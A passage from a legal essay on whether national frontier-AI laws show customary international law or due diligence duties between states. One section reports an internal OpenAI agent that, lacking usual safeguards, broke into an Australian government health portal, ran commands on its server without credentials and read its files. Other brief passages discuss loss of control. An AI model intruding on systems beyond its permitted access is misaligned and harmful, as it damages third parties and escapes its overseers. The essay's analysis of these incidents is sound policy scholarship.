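The laws' stated purposes include defence, a functioning market, consumer safety and control over content, which would all be reasons to regulate AI even if no model could ever harm another country. The American state laws are the most clearly concerned with catastrophe, but even they have a more modest aim than preventing it. According to one of SB 53's findings, incident reports are valuable because they help to monitor "post-deployment impacts", meaning the effects of products already in use.

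The laws of the EU and the American states seem to treat a frontier model as potentially hazardous, and its training as a convenient time to start monitoring the developer. They do not go as far as treating the training run itself as a hazardous activity. South Korea's law is similar but weaker, and China's filing rules mainly concern other matters.

SB 53 can also be read in a way that falls between these two: California had not decided whether frontier AI is hazardous and wanted to find out. The Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote presents the Act as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave society exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.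 Finding out whether an activity is hazardous is part of the due diligence that the Prevention Articles require, so this reading still gives the hazard case some support.

### How general is the practice?

At least 30 of the UN's 193 member states now have some kind of binding duty on AI: the 27 EU members, China, South Korea and, through state laws, the United States. This count overstates the amount of independent practice, because the EU's members acted through a single decision and the American states largely copied one another. By comparison, environmental impact assessment had spread to more than 80 countries some fifteen years before the International Court of Justice recognized a duty to conduct it in Pulp Mills.

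The count also depends on the duty in question:

- **Permission to train:** no states.
- **Notice of a training run:** 27 states, through one EU regulation.
- **Assessing the severe risks of very large models and reporting on them:** 29 states, through the EU, South Korea and the American state laws.

The International Law Commission accepts that relatively few states might be enough to establish a custom if their practice, and the inaction of others in response to it, is generally accepted as law. It cites an Australian court that in 2016 would not rule out proving a custom from a few instances, but thought this would be harder with fewer of them. The participating states should include those that have had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule. Few countries host a developer that could train a model above 10^26 FLOP, so which states are among the 30 matters more than how many there are.

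Secrecy further weakens the practice as evidence of custom. The International Law Commission requires other states to know of a practice before it can help to form custom, though the practice need not be public. The statutes are easy to find, but much of what happens under them is confidential, including California's internal-use summaries and the American survey of 2024. Other governments know about the export letter on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic disclosed it. A foreign ministry can therefore read the laws but would struggle to find out how often companies have had to comply with them.

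The laws are a little more consistent than their different thresholds suggest. As in the Fisheries case, the differences rule out a custom that fixes one number, but every training run above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25. If a model that large is sold in all these markets, the EU, South Korea and the three American states all require its developer to deal with severe risks, so the disagreement over the number matters only for smaller models.

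However, the instances must also be comparable. The International Law Commission recalls that in the 1927 Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, looked for precedents with "a close analogy" to the case before it. China's security assessment is a poor analogy to SB 53 because a chatbot could pass the assessment by refusing to criticize the government, even if it gave useful advice on making a pathogen.

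### Specially affected states

The idea that some states' practice matters more comes from the North Sea Continental Shelf judgment of 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with Germany by equidistance, a method that places the boundary equally far from the nearest points of each coast. A 1958 treaty contained this method, but Germany was not bound by the treaty, so the other two argued that the method had become customary law. The International Court of Justice disagreed. It held that practice could create custom within a short time, but that the practice had to be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and include the states "whose interests are specially affected".

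The court did not define "specially affected" states, but in that case they were evidently the coastal states with a seabed to divide. *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Heller, 2018) cites a dissenting judge's count that 26 of the 130 states then in existence had no coast, and so no immediate interest in the treaty. Countries without frontier developers differ from those landlocked states because other countries' AI models could harm them. An epidemic that started with the help of an American model could hurt Switzerland, for example, in a way that a boundary in the North Sea cannot.

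The doctrine is contested because governments can use it to claim more influence over the law. In 1995 the United States told the court that custom on nuclear weapons could not arise over the objection of the states that possessed them, because their interests were the most specially affected. Heller is not convinced that the court's 1996 opinion relied on this idea, even indirectly. Two dissenting judges criticized the court for not treating all states as specially affected by nuclear weapons. Heller concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give states in the Global South considerable power over custom.

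Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, also argues that the test should depend on the rule and not on a state's power. He points out that none of the parties in 1969 had proposed the doctrine. He also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which considers states developing laser weapons to be specially affected by rules on those weapons, and both the states that provide humanitarian aid and those that need it to be specially affected by rules on aid. In the recent climate proceedings at the International Court of Justice, Pakistan argued that the term "specially affected" does not refer only to powerful states. The court did not address the argument about custom.

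The International Law Commission also rejects relative power as the test for which states are specially affected. The laser example would make the United States and China the specially affected states for AI, because they host most of the leading developers. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, would have a fair claim too. The aid example would add the countries that a model might harm. That could be every country, as the two dissenting judges thought was the case for nuclear weapons. The broader version seems right for a rule meant to protect other countries.

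Neither version supports the claim that the AI laws express a custom. The United States and China regulate different things, and Britain has no binding duty. Most countries that might be victims have no comparable law. The International Law Commission counts inaction as practice only if it is deliberate, so their silence is not necessarily opposition, but it is not support either. More of them may legislate in time, but Sulaiman worries that states in the Global South often copy AI laws from the Global North without asking how these suit their own societies. Copied laws would increase the number of states with such laws but show little about what potential victims want from the countries that host the developers.

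### American practice as a whole

The United States is the hardest country to classify. Its federal government adopted a reporting duty and then dropped it, while three of its states passed laws that bind the same companies. The federal government has also tried to prevent more such laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill closely resembled SB 53, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the heaviest duties for companies with revenue of at least $500 million, and incident reports within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith reports that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to introduce it again.

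The United States is not clearly an opponent of the practice, even though the central government's position usually counts for more than a federal unit's. The International Law Commission says that the constitutional position of each organ may also matter, and notes that the court in the immunity case considered which Greek court's view prevailed under Greek law. Under American law, a letter from the White House cannot repeal a state statute, so developers in the United States must obey the state laws unless Congress overrides them.

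The federal reversal is more damaging because of its timing. An old inconsistency may matter little if consistent practice followed it, but here the revocation came after the duty. Conduct contrary to a rule can also count as a breach that leaves the rule intact, particularly if the government defends itself by claiming an exception. The Trump administration did not acknowledge a rule, so it claimed no exception.

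It seems best to judge American practice separately for each duty. It now counts against a customary rule requiring licensing or notice of training runs, since the federal government has disclaimed licensing and abandoned notice, and the states have introduced neither. On risk assessment and incident reports, American practice is divided and deserves less weight, but still some. The FRONTIER Act could change this, because it would apply some of these duties nationally above the same threshold.

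### The practice that is uniform enough to count

The EU, South Korea and the three American states all require companies that offer the largest general-purpose models on their markets to assess the severe risks and give a public authority some account of them. This fairly modest requirement is the only practice uniform enough to count as evidence of international law. Its details vary, but no more than those of the early laws on impact assessment did. The EU and the American states also require companies to report serious incidents, which is a slightly narrower common practice.

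This practice is consistent among the states that follow it, but it is not general. It covers one of the two main host countries only through laws that the central government has resisted, and most of the duties are too new to have much of a record. Including China would make the practice more representative, but would reduce the common rule to little more than a duty on companies to check an AI service before offering it to the public. Many countries require similar checks for toys and medicines without regarding their manufacture as a danger to neighbouring countries.

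## Whether states say they are legally bound

The EU, South Korea and three American states require risk assessments and reports, but these can help form customary international law only if governments believe that international law requires them. The statutes contain no statement of that belief. Governments would be more likely to express it when they discuss AI with one another, or when a foreign company's model has harmed their country.

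### Declarations, resolutions and a treaty

A non-binding text can be evidence of a legal belief. In the Rio Declaration, for example, states acknowledged a responsibility to prevent damage to one another's environment. Governments could acknowledge a similar duty in a declaration on AI, but they could also use the declaration only to make a political commitment or express a concern.

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held in England in November 2023. They recognized that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that many of the risks were inherently international. They made a political commitment to cooperate, but placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the companies developing frontier AI, not on the states that host them.

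Individual governments used similar language. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes China's representative at the summit as calling AI technologies "uncertain, unexplainable". The paper adds that the risks require government responses under international law, but the quoted words support only the concern, not this legal conclusion. It also quotes Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". A government can call something a priority without accepting a legal duty, which would apply whatever its priorities were.

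At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU reaffirmed their cooperation in the Seoul Declaration. Ministers from a larger group, which did not include China, also planned to work on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Such thresholds would be closer to the Prevention Articles than a FLOP count is, but the ministers presented them as future work, so their plan is a political commitment. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, class both summits' declarations as soft law, meaning texts that guide states without binding them.

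The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, went further with its Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues count 44 signatories as of December 2025 and describe the convention as binding on them, but a treaty generally binds a state only after the state ratifies it.

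Those duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For instance, each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with them. The convention largely excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with these values. Most training runs would therefore fall outside it. The convention also requires the parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI that may significantly affect human rights, including risks that arise in research. This is its closest equivalent to state-to-state notification, though "as appropriate" leaves governments considerable discretion. A state that ratifies accepts these duties towards the other parties, but ratification does not show that it thought it already had them.

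The General Assembly came closest to a legal duty in a March 2024 resolution, proposed by the United States, that called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Unlike the summit declarations, the resolution refers to law that already binds states, but it concerns the use of AI and not the danger that training a model in one country might pose to another. A second resolution, proposed by China and adopted that July, was a political commitment to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss cooperation and share experience. This was also a political commitment, because the Dialogue has no mandate to make rules.

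By September 2026 the concern had become more urgent. The Security Council held a meeting on the risks of AI, in which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part. Mediafax's *Premierul Australiei acuză un agent de inteligență artificială al OpenAI* says the discussions covered human control and the risks of autonomous agents. These are shared concerns, and the article attributes no claim about legal duties to any government. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries signed a joint statement calling on states to enact global AI standards together and ensure human control. The statement is a political commitment to make rules. In his UN speech, President Trump attacked calls to slow AI down.

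The United States and China also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They could use the channel to give the kind of warning that Article 8 of the Prevention Articles requires. But the agreement is a political commitment unless the two governments say they already owed each other such warnings.

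Statements such as the Bletchley Declaration are better evidence that governments know about the risks of frontier AI than that they believe they have legal obligations. A state that signed the declaration would struggle to argue after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen it, which matters because the Prevention Articles assess risk partly by what a state ought to have known.

### The Australian portal

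If governments believed that a host state must control its AI developers, they might be expected to complain to that state when something goes wrong. Australia had an opportunity to do so after an intrusion into one of its government websites in June 2026.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings,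 and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, by emailing an address where the public can report security weaknesses. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of it after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion at a press conference in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

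Australia complained publicly to OpenAI. Prime Minister Albanese conveyed his country's "extreme concern" to Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and objected to the delay in disclosure. Australia's legal responses were domestic. A taskforce would consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether Australian law was still fit for purpose, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The incident also strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. The United States appeared as another victim when news came that AI agents had also entered US government websites. Albanese said it was up to OpenAI to explain those breaches, according to FBC News.

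None of these accounts mentions a complaint to the United States. Australia may have made one privately, since governments often keep such exchanges confidential. To hold the United States responsible, Australia would have had to say something like that it should have made OpenAI contain its agents, or should have warned Australia. Such a claim, like those Costa Rica and Nicaragua made against each other, would have been evidence that Australia accepted the duty as law.

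Under Conclusion 10(3) of the ILC's conclusions on custom, a state's failure to react over time to a practice may be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided that it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. If Australia did stay silent towards the United States, the practice it failed to react to would be the American one of leaving the control of AI agents mostly to their developers. Its silence could therefore count only against a duty, because it would suggest that Australia thought the United States was free to act as it did.

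Even so, it would be weak evidence. Australia was able to react once it knew about the intrusion, but only about ten weeks passed between Albanese's announcement and early December, which is hardly "over time". The circumstances also did not clearly call for a protest to another government. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor", and reading file names has no physical consequences of the kind the Prevention Articles cover.

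Australia also had a non-legal reason for restraint. It was already in dispute with the United States over its social media ban for children under 16 and other rules for technology companies, according to Cyprus Mail. A government in that position might avoid another quarrel even if it thought it had a good legal claim. Silence is an even poorer guide to the views of countries that lack the technical staff to detect an intrusion or the lawyers to pursue a claim.

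A more serious incident would be more informative. If a foreign company's AI agent shut down hospitals and the victim's government still complained only to the company, the government's silence towards the host state would be harder to explain on other grounds.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI, but their argument does not depend on government statements or AI laws. They criticize existing rules for dealing piecemeal with risks such as those to consumer safety and privacy while leaving out human extinction. Laws that fail to address a threat are not good evidence that states feel obliged to address it, so these laws cannot be part of the proof.

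That criticism of the laws is somewhat too harsh. The article says Biden's 2023 order was limited to issues such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and the labour market, but the order also covered models that could evade human control. Its account of Californian law ends with the veto of SB 1047, but California has since addressed loss of control in SB 53, though mainly through disclosure requirements. Still, these corrections show only that legislators knew about the threat, not that they thought international law required them to act.

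The argument starts from the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Scientists agree that some risks exist, accept others but cannot put a probability on them, and dispute whether others exist at all. Druzin and colleagues put extinction through AI in the last category and argue that waiting for proof could mean acting too late. Small island states, whose representative said "The proof, we fear, will kill us," made the same argument in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, before the scientific consensus was as strong as it is now.

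The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, so the article has to extend it to AI. It cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology as evidence that states also use precaution to protect health, and notes that the Stockholm and Rio declarations justified environmental protection by its value to human beings. On this view, it would be odd to require states to take precautions against a chemical that might poison people but not against an AI system that might kill everyone.

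It is less clear whether precaution requires action or only permits it. The article relies on the 2011 advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which connected precaution with due diligence. The chamber said a state could breach its duty by disregarding "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence was insufficient. In the MOX Plant case, a dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about risks. If similar reasoning applied to frontier AI, governments might have to share information with one another as well as collect it from companies.

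The right to life is a more practical basis for the argument, because human rights courts and committees can hear complaints where other tribunals might lack jurisdiction. States must not take life arbitrarily, and must protect people from threats that private companies create. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in 2019 that this duty covers reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody dies. It also endorsed a precautionary approach to climate change and environmental damage.

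The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. According to Druzin and colleagues, the state must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of such activities. If a court classed AI training runs as dangerous activities, European states would have to regulate them more strictly than any of the AI laws do.

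The article extends the duty across borders by citing a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said states can be responsible for significant damage that activities on their territory cause to people abroad. It therefore argues that a host state must regulate a company whose AI might kill people anywhere, even though nobody can prove beforehand that it would.

### Where the argument is weakest

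Druzin and colleagues cite several of the authorities against their own position. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law. That observation has since become less persuasive on environmental matters. In 2011 the Seabed Chamber saw a trend towards customary status for precaution, and in 2024 the law of the sea tribunal stated that states "must apply the precautionary approach" to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

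The objection remains strong outside environmental law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that general international law restricts the precautionary principle to the environment, and the WTO's Appellate Body wrote in 1998 that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation" elsewhere. Much of the health evidence in Trouwborst's article comes from rules that permit precaution rather than require it. Under one WTO agreement, for instance, members "may provisionally adopt" protective measures where the science is insufficient. EU courts have required precaution, but they were applying EU law.

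Permission to restrict AI as a precaution would still be useful to governments. If the EU banned a model and the United States challenged the ban under trade rules, precaution might help the EU defend it. But permission to restrict AI does not legally oblige a government to do so.

The strictest version of precaution would make developers prove that their models are safe before selling them. The article calls this logical, since developers should understand their own products, but concedes that this version lacks sufficient international support. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in this way.

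The human rights cases also establish less than they appear to. In Daniel Billy v. Australia (2022), which the article cites, the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The European court has also used a narrower test in some cases, asking whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. A forecast that some future model might escape control would be unlikely to meet this test.

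Several of these sources do not bind the main host states. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to neither the United States nor China, and the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has long denied that it applies outside US territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds all states. The basic right is customary, but the duties that regional courts have derived from it may not all be.

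The argument works best for Britain and France, which are home to Google DeepMind and Mistral AI and are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Even there, the convention mostly protects people within the state's own territory. In Duarte Agostinho (2024), a case brought by young Portuguese against Portugal and 32 other states, the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend the other states' climate change duties to people in Portugal. A person in Kenya who feared harm from a model trained in London would face the same difficulty.

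The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI to address existential risks would do more harm than good, because those risks are speculative and AI's benefits are certain. Critics of precautionary AI rules often draw on Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear*, but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts precaution for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. This is a good reply to the claim that precaution makes no sense for AI, but it does not settle whether the law requires precaution.

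Even if the argument succeeds, it would not make a particular notification or licensing rule compulsory. States would have a duty to do something about extinction risk, but the article deliberately leaves open what form regulation should take. A government could meet that duty with a licensing law, a reporting law or perhaps well-funded inspectors.

In the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a collection of governments' views, the Netherlands commented on the Commission's draft conclusions. It wrote that underlying principles may matter for determining what a customary rule contains without necessarily helping to show that the rule exists. On this reasoning, precaution could make an existing duty of care stricter when applied to AI, even if it is too disputed to create a new duty.

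Other scholars start from due diligence. Villalobos and Maas list Antonio Coco and Talita Dias among those who apply existing international law to AI, citing their chapter on "Due Diligence Obligations in the Employment of AI Technologies". As its title indicates, the chapter deals with employing AI, and it appears in a handbook on warfare, so its subject is not closely related to commercial training runs. Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, a general treaty to which states add more detailed agreements later, with specific obligations on issues where states already converge. Their proposal suggests that existing law leaves important details unsettled, though it is compatible with the view that a general duty already exists.

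### Necessity instead of obligation

Governments may act because they think a measure is necessary, without believing that any law requires it. Some lawyers include this in the subjective element of custom, whose full Latin name, *opinio juris sive necessitatis*, means a belief in law or necessity. In its comments to the International Law Commission, Austria argued that *sive* ("or") gives necessity a separate status, and regretted that the draft conclusions did not discuss it.

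The first states to follow a new practice cannot correctly believe that custom already requires it, so if only that belief counted, new custom could start only from a mistake. New custom more plausibly starts with a sense that the practice is necessary and ought to become law.

If a belief in necessity were enough, the AI laws would be much better evidence of international law. The California legislature's finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks would then do much to supply the missing element.

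But Austria's explanation fits these laws poorly. Austria was referring to conduct that would otherwise be unlawful and that states considered politically, economically or morally necessary. A state that departs from an existing rule has to justify itself to other states, and its justification may show what it thinks the new rule should be. Requiring a Californian company to publish a safety framework breaks no international rule, so California did not have to justify the requirement to other countries.

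A state's belief that a law is necessary is also too broad a test for customary international law. Legislatures usually think their safety laws are necessary, including those on seat belts and electrical sockets. If that belief turned a common practice into custom, much of domestic safety law would become international law once enough countries had copied it. The International Law Commission's rule that a practice does not by itself prove that states feel legally bound to follow it exists partly to prevent this. During the Commission's discussions, one member worried that referring to the deduction of rules weakened this rule.

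Necessity therefore seems more useful for explaining how a custom begins than for showing that one exists. Legislators who consider AI rules necessary could later see them as something states owe each other, but governments' statements so far do not show that this has happened.

The United States would be particularly hard to persuade that custom already binds it. In its comments to the International Law Commission, it insisted on "strict requirements" for both elements of custom and repeated the North Sea standard of extensive and virtually uniform practice. Israel wanted only final and conclusive acts to count, which would exclude bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed but never finalized. Neither comment settles the law, but the United States, a main host of frontier AI, would probably apply the standard in its comments to any claim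 that it is already bound.

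## What the laws can prove without a new customary rule

A country harmed by a foreign AI model may not have to prove that a new customary rule on AI exists. Existing custom requires states to exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to other countries, or at least to their environment. The injured country could claim that the host state breached this general duty, and cite national AI laws as evidence that the host state knew of the risk, that precautions were feasible, and that a reasonable state would have taken them.

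Domestic negligence law works similarly. Someone who trips over a ladder that a builder left across the pavement can argue, without citing a statute about ladders, that the builder took too little care. Evidence that other builders put up a barrier helps their case.

### Applying an old duty to a new activity

Under the commentary to Conclusion 2 of the United Nations text on custom, lawyers may use deduction as an aid, "with caution", particularly when a possible rule operates against the background of a more general rule that itself reflects accepted practice. Deduction helps in applying the test of practice and acceptance as law, but does not replace it. A lawyer who deduced from the duty of prevention that every state must license training runs above 10^26 FLOP would go too far, because no state does so. It is safer to claim that a particular state did too little, given what it knew,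 because this applies the existing duty to new facts and does not require a more specific rule.

In its advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (2025) applied the duty of prevention to a global process to which every country contributes. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. The court held that states must regulate public and private operators, enforce the rules and monitor compliance. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts take them seriously as statements of the law.

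Suppose a Californian company loses control of a model, which then disables hospitals in Mexico. Mexico would not have to show that the US government was behind the company's conduct. The International Court of Justice explained that when a state fails to regulate private companies with due diligence, the failure is the state's own. A precedent dates from 1986, when chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine. The International Law Commission records that Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for failing to prevent the accident by adequately regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

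The United States could not defend itself by saying that its officials had used all the powers Congress gave them. It defeated a similar argument from Britain in the Alabama arbitration of 1872. During the American Civil War, shipyards in neutral Britain had built warships for the Confederacy. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient". The ILC cites the case in its commentary to Article 3 of the Prevention Articles, where it describes the required care as that of "a good Government". A state's own laws are therefore evidence of its diligence, but international law can require more than those laws do.

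Mexico might still struggle to find a court that could hear the case, because the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Mexico would probably have to make the argument through diplomatic channels.

### Evidence that the government knew

Under the commentary to Article 3, a state does not bear the risk of an activity's consequences unless it knew or should have known that the activity carried a risk of significant harm. A statute can show that knowledge better than a newspaper article or a scientist's warning, because it records what the state itself believed.

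The American order of 2023, for example, mentioned the evasion of human control in its definition of the models it covered, so the federal government could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen a loss of control. SB 53 would add California's finding that advanced models might pose catastrophic risks. The revocation of the order does not affect this evidence, because the order still shows what the government knew in 2023.

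AI laws differ in what they prove a government knew. China's 2023 filing rules are evidence of concern about what chatbots write, so a claimant trying to prove that Beijing knew about loss of control would do better to cite its 2024 safety framework. South Korea's law shows that its government expected dangerous models, but in January 2026 officials believed that no existing model met the law's criteria. This would help South Korea if an earlier model had caused the harm.

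Knowledge is probably the easiest of the three facts to prove, even without the laws. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey does not show that such a catastrophe is likely, but the International Court of Justice does not require certainty. In its climate opinion, the Court endorsed the Seabed Disputes Chamber's view of plausible risks and treated precaution as part of the duty to prevent environmental harm.

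### Evidence that precautions were feasible

According to the International Court of Justice, states should use readily available technologies that can address a risk, though cost and a state's capabilities also affect what can be expected of it. The same reasoning should apply to legal measures. If one government has already introduced a precaution at low cost, another will find it hard to argue that it is impossible.

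The EU's notification duty is useful evidence because the notice it requires is so short. The United States also has its own evidence, a Commerce Department estimate that quarterly reporting would take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year. That is roughly the work of three full-time employees, in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If Mexico complained that the United States had not known about the training run, the United States could not plausibly reply that finding out would have been too expensive.

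The laws are weaker evidence that licensing training runs would be feasible. China reviews chatbots before release, but it reviews the finished product, not the training. Nobody knows how long an official would need to decide whether a training run was safe, or whether anyone could decide this before the model existed.

A feasible precaution may also be useless. A notice to Brussels does not by itself stop a model from escaping, so Mexico would have to explain what the United States could have done with the information. This matters especially for compensation. A state can breach its duty without causing damage, but the International Court of Justice requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury before the state has to pay. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers compensation and responsibility for AI harm across borders to be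 inadequately theorized, and a missing notice would be a difficult first case for developing that theory.

### Evidence of what a reasonable state does

It is harder to use the laws to show what a reasonable state would have done. The International Law Commission expects national legislation to incorporate "accepted international standards". The International Court of Justice accepts that standards can come from non-binding texts, including recommended technical norms and practices. A 2025 resolution by the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, lists international rules and standards among the factors that determine due diligence, along with scientific knowledge, available technologies and each state's capabilities. None of the three expressly makes other countries' statutes a standard.

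The laws can still be evidence, at least of the modest practice they share. If a host country did not require developers of very large models to assess severe risks and report on them, one could fairly ask how else it stayed informed. The United Kingdom could answer that its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. That might be adequate, because the Prevention Articles leave the choice of measures largely to each state. But if a major developer refused to cooperate and the government did nothing, relying on agreements would be much harder to defend.

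The International Court of Justice also requires more care from a state as harm becomes more probable or more serious. The ILC adds that a procedure that is reasonable at one time may not be reasonable later, so a state has to keep up with technological change. A quarterly summary of risks that might have been enough for the models of 2023 might be too little for models that can break into other companies' networks.

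### Repealing a precaution

A state that repeals a precaution does not necessarily breach its duty of due diligence. It may have learned that the risk is smaller than it feared, found that the measure did not work, or replaced it with something better.

However, repeal makes it difficult for the state to argue that it did not know about the risk or could not have acted, which leaves the question of whether it had a good reason. When the United States revoked its reporting duty, it did not claim that large models had turned out to be safe, and it later cited only the burden on developers. That burden is a legitimate consideration, but at an estimated 5,000 hours it is a weak reason for giving up this duty. There was also no immediate federal replacement. The voluntary tests came almost a year and a half later, when models had become far more capable.

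The best American defence might come from the state laws that the federal government has tried to stop. California's legislature is an organ of the United States, so Washington could cite SB 53 as part of the American system for controlling the risk. Due diligence concerns the care a country actually takes, and SB 53 was in force, though Mexico would reply that the federal government had opposed such laws. SB 53 may still not have been enough, because it did not clearly require a report on the attack on Hugging Face.

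New York's repeal is less damaging because the state kept other duties when it dropped its ban on dangerous deployments. A claimant could cite the original ban to show that legislators had considered a stronger precaution workable. The ban would be poor evidence that the precaution would have worked, since nobody ever enforced it.

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice considered notification and consultation particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, for example when a state changes its policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. This suggests that a repeal might also call for a warning to other countries. But there is no comparable collective effort on frontier AI, so the opinion is weak support for concluding that the United States should have consulted anyone before revoking the 2023 order.

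### Does the duty cover harm from software?

The most serious objection is that the duty of prevention developed mainly in environmental law. The climate opinion consistently describes it as a duty to prevent significant harm "to the environment". A hospital's computer system is not part of the environment in any ordinary sense, so applying the duty to AI might in effect create a new rule.

The duty to prevent harm to other states grew partly out of disputes over warships. The Corfu Channel case arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Alabama case also concerned warships. Most of the governments that supported applying the duty to climate change relied on the general nature of the principle behind Corfu Channel. The Prevention Articles also define harm to include harm to people and property. It would seem arbitrary to exclude an epidemic or a chemical plant explosion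 caused by a model because the chain of events began with software.

Governments disagree about whether the duty covers harm that stays inside computers. Costa Rica believes it extends to non-physical harm, and gives online incitement and disinformation as examples. France, Estonia and several other countries also regard due diligence in cyberspace as legally binding. But in 2021 a UN expert group could agree only that states are expected to take reasonable steps against harmful cyber activity on their territory, which falls short of recognizing a duty. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, supports applying the rule to computer networks, but notes that technologically powerful states in particular have preferred to "wait and see". He also finds states reluctant to commit themselves to notifying one another. The states that host frontier developers are among the most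 technologically powerful, so their caution weakens this argument.

The argument is therefore fairly strong for deaths and physical damage and much weaker for stolen data or manipulated opinion. Even for physical harm, a claimant should not assume that the standard from the climate opinion applies unchanged. The court called that standard "stringent" partly because the science of climate change is beyond dispute, whereas researchers still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The possible severity of the harm would push the standard back up, but no one knows by how much.

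### Can a few recent laws set a standard?

Another objection is that a handful of governments should not be able to decide what counts as reasonable for everyone else. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration, which the International Law Commission quotes in its commentary to Article 3, states that some countries' standards may be inappropriate for others and impose unwarranted costs on them, especially developing countries.

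For frontier AI this matters less than for car exhausts. Only the countries where developers train the largest models would have to regulate such training, and most of them are rich or, like China, have a capable administration. The ILC expects more care from states with advanced economies and institutions. Nobody could reasonably criticize Malawi for lacking a compute threshold. If a developer did build a very large data centre there, Malawi would still have to be vigilant, but only as far as its resources allowed.

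The newness of the laws is more worrying. Years of use have shown that pressure valves prevent boiler explosions, but there is little evidence yet that AI safety frameworks prevent harm. A tribunal might reasonably regard the AI laws as experiments and hesitate to blame a country for waiting to see the results, though waiting becomes harder to excuse as incidents accumulate.

### Would governments stop legislating?

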